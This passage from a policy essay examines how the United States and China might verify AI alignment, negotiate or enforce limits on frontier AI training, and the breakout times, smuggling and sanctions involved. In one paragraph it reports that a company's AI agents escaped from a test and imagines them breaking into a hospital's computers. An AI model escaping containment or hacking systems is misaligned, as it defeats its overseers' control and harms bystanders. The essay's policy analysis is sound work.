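The model might be safe even if a step failed, but the argument would no longer show it.

Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who expect later safety cases to use mathematical models and formal proofs. A proof would be ideal between rivals because anyone can check it without trusting its author. Dong points out that mathematicians' methods can already sometimes prove that a program written by an AI does what it should. However, such a proof covers only that program, and the AI might later write a different one.

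Joint testing could at least stop the two countries from arguing about how to test models. The British and American institutes have jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but their countries are allies. China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote in 2025, though they cite a study that found five Chinese institutions together doing similar work.

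Open-weight models would be an easy place to start, because both countries can already download them. Each could test the same model separately and then compare results. If American and Chinese scientists reached opposite conclusions about a model to which both had full access, they would not be justified in certifying each other's secret models. If they agreed, they would have a shared method to build on.

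Dong wants such testing to be continuous, independent and jointly designed, not a one-off certificate. He expects the two sides to keep disagreeing about where to draw red lines and where the test data should come from. He also objects that mostly American institutions write the standards for American models, and that outsiders can't tell who did the assessment. An American official could make a similar complaint about a Chinese company's promise if nobody outside China had checked it.

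### What each proposal needs

All the main proposals need somebody to judge alignment at some point, but they differ a lot in how often and how soon.

| Position | When someone must judge alignment | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty against superintelligence | Before the halt ends | An executive council, at first the United States and China |
| Development under inspection | During the development of each frontier model | Safety institutes or national regulators |
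| One international body | Before it builds each more capable design | The body's own scientists and member states |
| Pacing | Before slowed research speeds up again | Governments, with advice from companies and other experts |
| No binding regime | Before each new model goes into use | The developer, under its own country's law |

Inspection needs these judgements soonest and most often, and safety institutes would have to accept each other's.

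An international body would avoid part of this problem because its scientists would all work on the same model, so no country would have to give its model weights to another. Supporters could make more of this advantage, but sharing a model does not make it easier to understand.

When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on who has to prove what. Righetti proposes harder tests on the assumption that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous before they can stop it. Miotti and a co-author would instead make developers provide evidence that their systems are safe, as other high-risk industries do. Ideally, developers would have to show that they understood how their system reached its conclusions, but Miotti and his co-author accept that nobody can do this yet and suggest that regulators might have to settle for broader assessments of risk.

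Putting the burden of proof on developers is much safer if catastrophe is a serious possibility, but if regulators applied this strictly today, no frontier model could pass. If they settled for broader assessments, they would again have to decide how much doubt to accept. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check such decisions when developers make them. They also expect acceptable levels of risk to differ between regions, but a treaty would need one level for every country.

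### Deciding when to end a halt

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body", so they propose stopping development before anyone has to judge whether such a system is aligned. This is a strong argument against relying on inspectors now. But ending the halt would require the same judgement about a far more capable system.

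Some proponents of a halt on AI development would lift it only if, among other conditions, alignment research had a years-long record of success. That record would have to come from weaker systems, so it would leave out the problems that most worry these proponents, unless researchers also had a theory that explained why their methods would keep working on stronger ones.

Another condition, a consensus among experts, depends on who counts as an expert. The *International AI Safety Report* is probably the closest thing to a starting point. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, and the 2026 edition lists China among them but not the United States. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the report makes no policy recommendations. It is also much easier to agree on a summary of the evidence than to agree that the evidence is strong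 enough to risk everyone's lives on it.

Because the executive council acts only by consensus, neither government could declare alignment solved on its own. That is little protection if both want to resume development, for instance because their economies are suffering or each thinks it would win the next race. World leaders might also add conditions for ending the halt that are unrelated to alignment. Scher and colleagues mention unemployment and the concentration of power, and a government that disliked superintelligence for those reasons could prolong the halt after the technical problem was solved.

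The council would also be judging the risk of going ahead against the risk of waiting. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Suppose that each year there was a 2% chance of a secret project succeeding and causing a catastrophe. Over another 20 years, the chance would be:

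1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

Leaders who believed this might go ahead with a method they thought had a 20% chance of failing, if they expected 20 more years of research to improve it only slightly. A 20% risk is twice what Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable today. The halt could then end without anyone having shown that the new system was aligned.

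## Would the United States and China sign, and would others comply?

A halt on superintelligence could begin only if the United States and China both agreed, and other binding limits would be much weaker if either stayed out. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI, to warn each other about serious incidents and, according to the American side, to keep people involved in military decisions. Neither had promised to limit what its companies may train or run.

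### What governments have agreed so far

The most binding agreement is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation, separate from the European Union. States that ratify the convention must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, but they have more freedom in how they deal with private companies. The convention does not cover national defence, and it lets governments exempt work that protects national security. The Biden administration signed it, but the United States isn't bound until it ratifies. China took no part in the negotiations. States that ratify report on their own compliance, and the convention gives foreign inspectors no right to enter data centres.

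The AI agreements between the United States and China are political commitments, which either government could drop without breaking any law. Cooperation before 2026 was limited. The two countries held a round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The first session took place in September during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

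Later that month Xi visited Washington, where the two sides formally established the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese government calls them the "AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American title doesn't mean the talks are about systems that outperform people at everything.

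*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced that both sides had agreed to use the new term. But *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses only "AI". The name hardly matters, but the mismatch is a reason for caution when only one government has described an agreement.

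The incident channel is the most practical result, though Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify. In mid-November the governments still hadn't announced who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

Suppose an American company's agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers. A quick warning from the US might stop China from treating this as an attack by the US government. But a government that had ordered such an attack could send the same warning, and China could not check whether it was true. A warning channel would work much better if each country could see some of the other's evidence.

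Other efforts involve more countries but commit them to less. The UN General Assembly has created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. It has also created a scientific panel of 40 experts, which summarises evidence but doesn't prescribe policy. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in September that the UN should have a central role in governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

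On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", under which countries would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Britain plans to pursue it while chairing the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The United States and China both belong to the G20, whereas China is outside the Council of Europe's convention and the network of safety institutes. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could block or weaken the compact.

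| Agreement | How binding | Limit on compute | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Legally binding on states that ratify it | None | States report on themselves |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Political commitment | None | None |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Political commitment, known from the American account | None | None announced |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | Discussion and advice | None | None |
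| Manchester Compact | Proposal | None proposed | "Independent checks", not yet defined |

### What happened in November

The White House had promised another exchange by November. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan contained no commitment to slow AI development.

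Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on 19 November, but it is much less clear whether the dialogue itself held a separate session. By early December, neither government appeared to have reported one, published a joint text or announced any exchange of testing methods. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but doesn't explain what they are, and it is a weak source for such an important claim.

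The clearest result comes from a television interview Bessent gave the next day, described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then, more narrowly, that AI shouldn't be "autonomous for major military actions". The first version could rule out a drone that chooses its own target, while the second might allow thousands of such drones as long as a person had ordered the operation.

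*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Compliance would be very hard to verify, because a satellite can't show whether an officer considered an AI system's recommendation for an hour or approved it in two seconds. The agreement could still be useful if it led both armed forces to write stricter orders, since neither wants to start a war by accident. But it doesn't limit AI training or the use of AI to do AI research.

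### Reasons to think they would refuse

Trump had already rejected a slowdown in September, and he went further on the day he met Xi. He told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "anything to control and stifle SI" and wouldn't allow it. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he opposed "robust regulation", while EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he opposed global regulation, which would be a more direct rejection of a treaty. With either wording, it is hard to imagine Trump signing a cap on training.

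Even a president who wanted a treaty would need two-thirds of the senators voting to approve it. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, three years after President Clinton signed it. A president can make some agreements without the Senate, but the next president can usually leave them just as easily. China would have good reason to question how long an American commitment would last.

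Xi has sounded more willing. At the Shenzhen summit he called for the two countries to cooperate on AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, and The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he had urged safeguards at the White House in September. This is weak evidence that China would accept a cap, because Xi risks little by asking for safeguards while Trump is refusing them. Xi also promoted wider use of AI at the summit.

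Whether China would sign might depend on how high the limit was. If both countries had to stop at the current frontier, American companies would keep their better models and China would stay behind. A limit far below the frontier would remove more of the American advantage, at least in new training, so it would be more attractive to China and harder for the United States to accept.

American chip policy also makes an agreement less likely. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that the new rules cover chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent over the internet. A few days earlier, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) had accused the United States of contradicting itself by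 calling for cooperation while limiting technology exports.

The United States has also been organising the countries that supply the AI industry. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for chips, minerals and AI, with partners including Japan and South Korea. A treaty that denied chips to violators would need cooperation from many of the same countries. But Chinese officials may see the group as a way to hold China back, and would probably want proof that complying with the treaty would give China access to the group's products.

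China may not want the chips that Belfield's plan would offer in return for accepting inspections. Bessent said that China could buy Nvidia's H200, the company's second-tier chip, but was ordering very few because it was trying to build its own. If that is the reason, the plan gives China less incentive to accept inspections. China might still want the best American chips, which are not on offer.

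### The dispute over copied models

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The method is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company might send an American model millions of questions and train its own model to give similar answers. Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

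Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up so much. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Besides affecting trust, the disagreement bears on the argument that China would race ahead if the United States stopped. If the American official is right, a pause by American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have no newer models to copy, and the argument would be weaker. If distillation is only one factor among several, Chinese companies could keep improving without American models, and the argument is stronger.

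Distillation is also a problem for compute limits, because a company that copies a model needs compute to train its own but doesn't need to repeat the work that went into the original. A country outside an agreement could therefore get closer to the frontier than its own chips would otherwise allow, as long as members kept selling access to their best models. Members could restrict that access, but they would have to restrict it for customers everywhere, because a copier can use accounts in another country.

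### Reasons to think they might agree

The two governments have a clear shared interest in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals. Stopping a terrorist group from getting help with a virus, for example, would not put either country at a disadvantage to the other. Bessent said in September that he wanted the two governments to agree on the main risks, and named runaway agents and non-state groups, according to 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

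The United States and China would find it hard to agree on how to keep non-state groups from misusing AI. These groups can use open-weight models without anyone's permission, and Chinese companies publish many of the best ones. Stopping those releases would hurt China more than the United States, whose companies mostly keep their best models closed. A cap on the largest training runs would hurt the United States more. The two governments might be able to trade one restriction for the other, though each would have to give up something its companies do well.

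Talks can also help a government that distrusts its rival. Former American officials told Chow that AI safety talks would give the United States valuable insight into China's progress, risks and vulnerabilities. That prospect also gives Chinese officials good reason to say very little, so the benefit may shrink once both sides think of the talks this way.

Public concern is growing, at least in the United States, where most adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that prominent people in technology and politics called for stricter regulation for weeks before the September summit. The poll is better evidence of support for domestic rules than for a treaty, because someone can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose letting Chinese inspectors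 into American data centres.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought its working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating. Small steps have sometimes come just before larger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the partial nuclear test ban less than two months after agreeing to set up their hotline in June 1963, but they had been negotiating about tests for years, and by then both wanted a ban. The American and Chinese governments haven't begun to negotiate a compute limit.

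A quarrel over tariffs might also stop the AI talks, because they take place under the two countries' trade negotiations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariff cuts and a trade truce still to settle.

### Countries that stay outside

An agreement between the two leading countries would cover most of the world's AI computing power. By Abecassis and colleagues' estimate, the United States has about 75% and China 15%, which leaves 10% for everyone else. That is still a lot. If 10% of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counts were outside the agreement, and they were about as powerful as the average:

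0.1 × 20.2 million ≈ 2 million chips

Two million chips would be enough for 100 clusters of 20,000. If the chips were as fast as H100s, each cluster could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in just under five months. So an agreement between two countries might be enough at first, but other countries would soon have to join or lose access to large numbers of chips.

Stopping would also give others more reason to continue. A mid-sized country gains little by building its own frontier model while American and Chinese companies are far ahead, but if those companies stopped, it could eventually have the best model in the world. Members would need to offer it something better, such as cheap access to existing models and a vote on later decisions, or threaten it with serious losses.

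Threats would work best if the United States and China made them together, since few countries could afford to lose trade with both. But each has partners it might want to protect, and under MIRI's draft either could veto a collective response by the executive council to a violation by a friendly country. The veto also makes the council a poor means of punishing the United States or China themselves.

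### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a country that abandons an agreement would need to build what the agreement forbids. The term comes from nuclear policy, and the negotiators of the 2015 deal with Iran aimed for about a year. A long breakout time gives other countries a chance to respond and makes breaking the agreement less attractive.

Monitoring alone doesn't lengthen it much. Under most of the plans, countries keep their chips in data centres on their own territory, where inspectors can count them and check what they are doing. A government that expelled the inspectors would still have the chips. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, a large training run would take:

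| H100s available | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 5 months | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 4 weeks | 9 to 10 months |
| 1 million | 3 days | 4 weeks |

These times assume that the chips are already connected and that the data, software and staff are ready. A real breakout would probably take longer, especially with a million chips, but a government that planned to leave could do much of this work in advance. Better algorithms would shorten the times every year. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a run that takes four weeks today would take under ten days after one year and about three days after two.

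Governments could lengthen the breakout time by removing the fast connections between chips, moving chips abroad or destroying them. But users would lose some of the services the chips provide, and a country that sends its chips abroad has to trust the host. Destroying chips would cause the longest delay, because the country would have to make or buy new ones. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chipmaking, so the delay might be longer there than in the United States.

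The two countries would also have very different breakout times. The United States has five times as much computing power, so it could finish a training run in one month that would take China five. The ratio would stay the same if both gave up the same share of their chips. To match China without adding Chinese chips, the United States would have to give up four-fifths of its capacity, going from 75% of today's total to 15%. China might reasonably ask for this, but an American president who wants to keep the lead would almost certainly refuse.

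For models that already exist, the breakout time could be close to zero, because a government that had secretly kept a copy of a forbidden model would need only enough chips to run it. An agreement reached after someone has trained a very dangerous model would therefore give other countries much less warning than one reached before.

### Sanctions and smuggling

Sanctions work slowly. A ban on chip sales can stop a country from expanding its computing capacity over several years, but it can't stop one that already has 100,000 chips from finishing a training run in four weeks. Sanctions are more useful as a threat, because a government may decide not to break out if it expects to lose most of its trade for years.

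That threat would be strongest against small countries. The United States and China could hurt each other badly, for example by withholding chipmaking equipment or rare earth minerals, but both already use these restrictions in ordinary disputes. The United States can't threaten to cut off products it already withholds, so it might have to relax some of its export controls before chip sanctions could deter China from breaking an agreement.

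Those controls also provide some evidence about how well a treaty's chip rules might work. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes computers with the company's chips are being smuggled (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). The low end of Scher and colleagues' estimate for China is 100,000 smuggled H100s. One project could use that many to pass 10^26 FLOP in about four weeks if it could collect them all, though smuggled chips are probably spread among many owners.

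A treaty might stop chip smuggling better than export controls do, because the Chinese government has little reason to enforce an American rule meant to hold China back. If China signed a treaty and intended to comply, its police and customs officers could help find smuggled chips. If it intended to cheat, it could use existing smuggling networks to supply a secret project. Today's smuggling is therefore weak evidence of whether China would comply. But it makes an early count of chips more important, since any chips that inspectors miss at the start could stay hidden.

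### Enforcement by force

If a breakout takes weeks and sanctions take years, only sabotage or military attack may be fast enough to stop it. MIRI's draft allows both as a last resort, and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on the threat of them without a treaty. Such action might work against a small country, though it would do terrible harm, but it could start a nuclear war if used against the United States or China.

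Supporters can argue that a treaty makes such a war less likely. Each government would know in advance what was forbidden, inspectors would help settle false alarms, and a country that expected an attack would be less likely to cheat. These are real advantages over a crisis without rules, but they depend on each side believing the other would carry out the threat. China might doubt that an American president would risk a nuclear war over one training run, especially if experts disagreed about whether the model would be dangerous.

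Another danger is that one government misreads the other's actions. A government that expels inspectors might be preparing to break out, or it might have caught one of them spying. If the breakout time were three days, its rival would have to decide almost immediately which explanation was right. A breakout time of a year would let the two governments negotiate, bring in other countries and allow inspectors to return. Lengthening the breakout time therefore does more to prevent a war than a stronger threat would.

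Strong enforcement also makes an agreement harder to sign. A rule that let the United States bomb an illegal data centre in China would presumably let China bomb one in Virginia, and two-thirds of the US Senate seems very unlikely to vote for that. If negotiators removed the threat of bombing, more governments might sign, but they would have less protection against a country that left the agreement.

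Chips that stop working unless both governments regularly renew a licence could reduce this problem. Inspectors could refuse to renew a suspicious data centre's licence instead of having someone attack it. If the suspicion was wrong, they could switch the chips back on. A government that wanted to break out would first have to defeat the locks on thousands of chips, which would give its rival more time. But the locks would have to withstand an attack by a state, and each government would have to let its rival help decide whether its most important computers stayed on.
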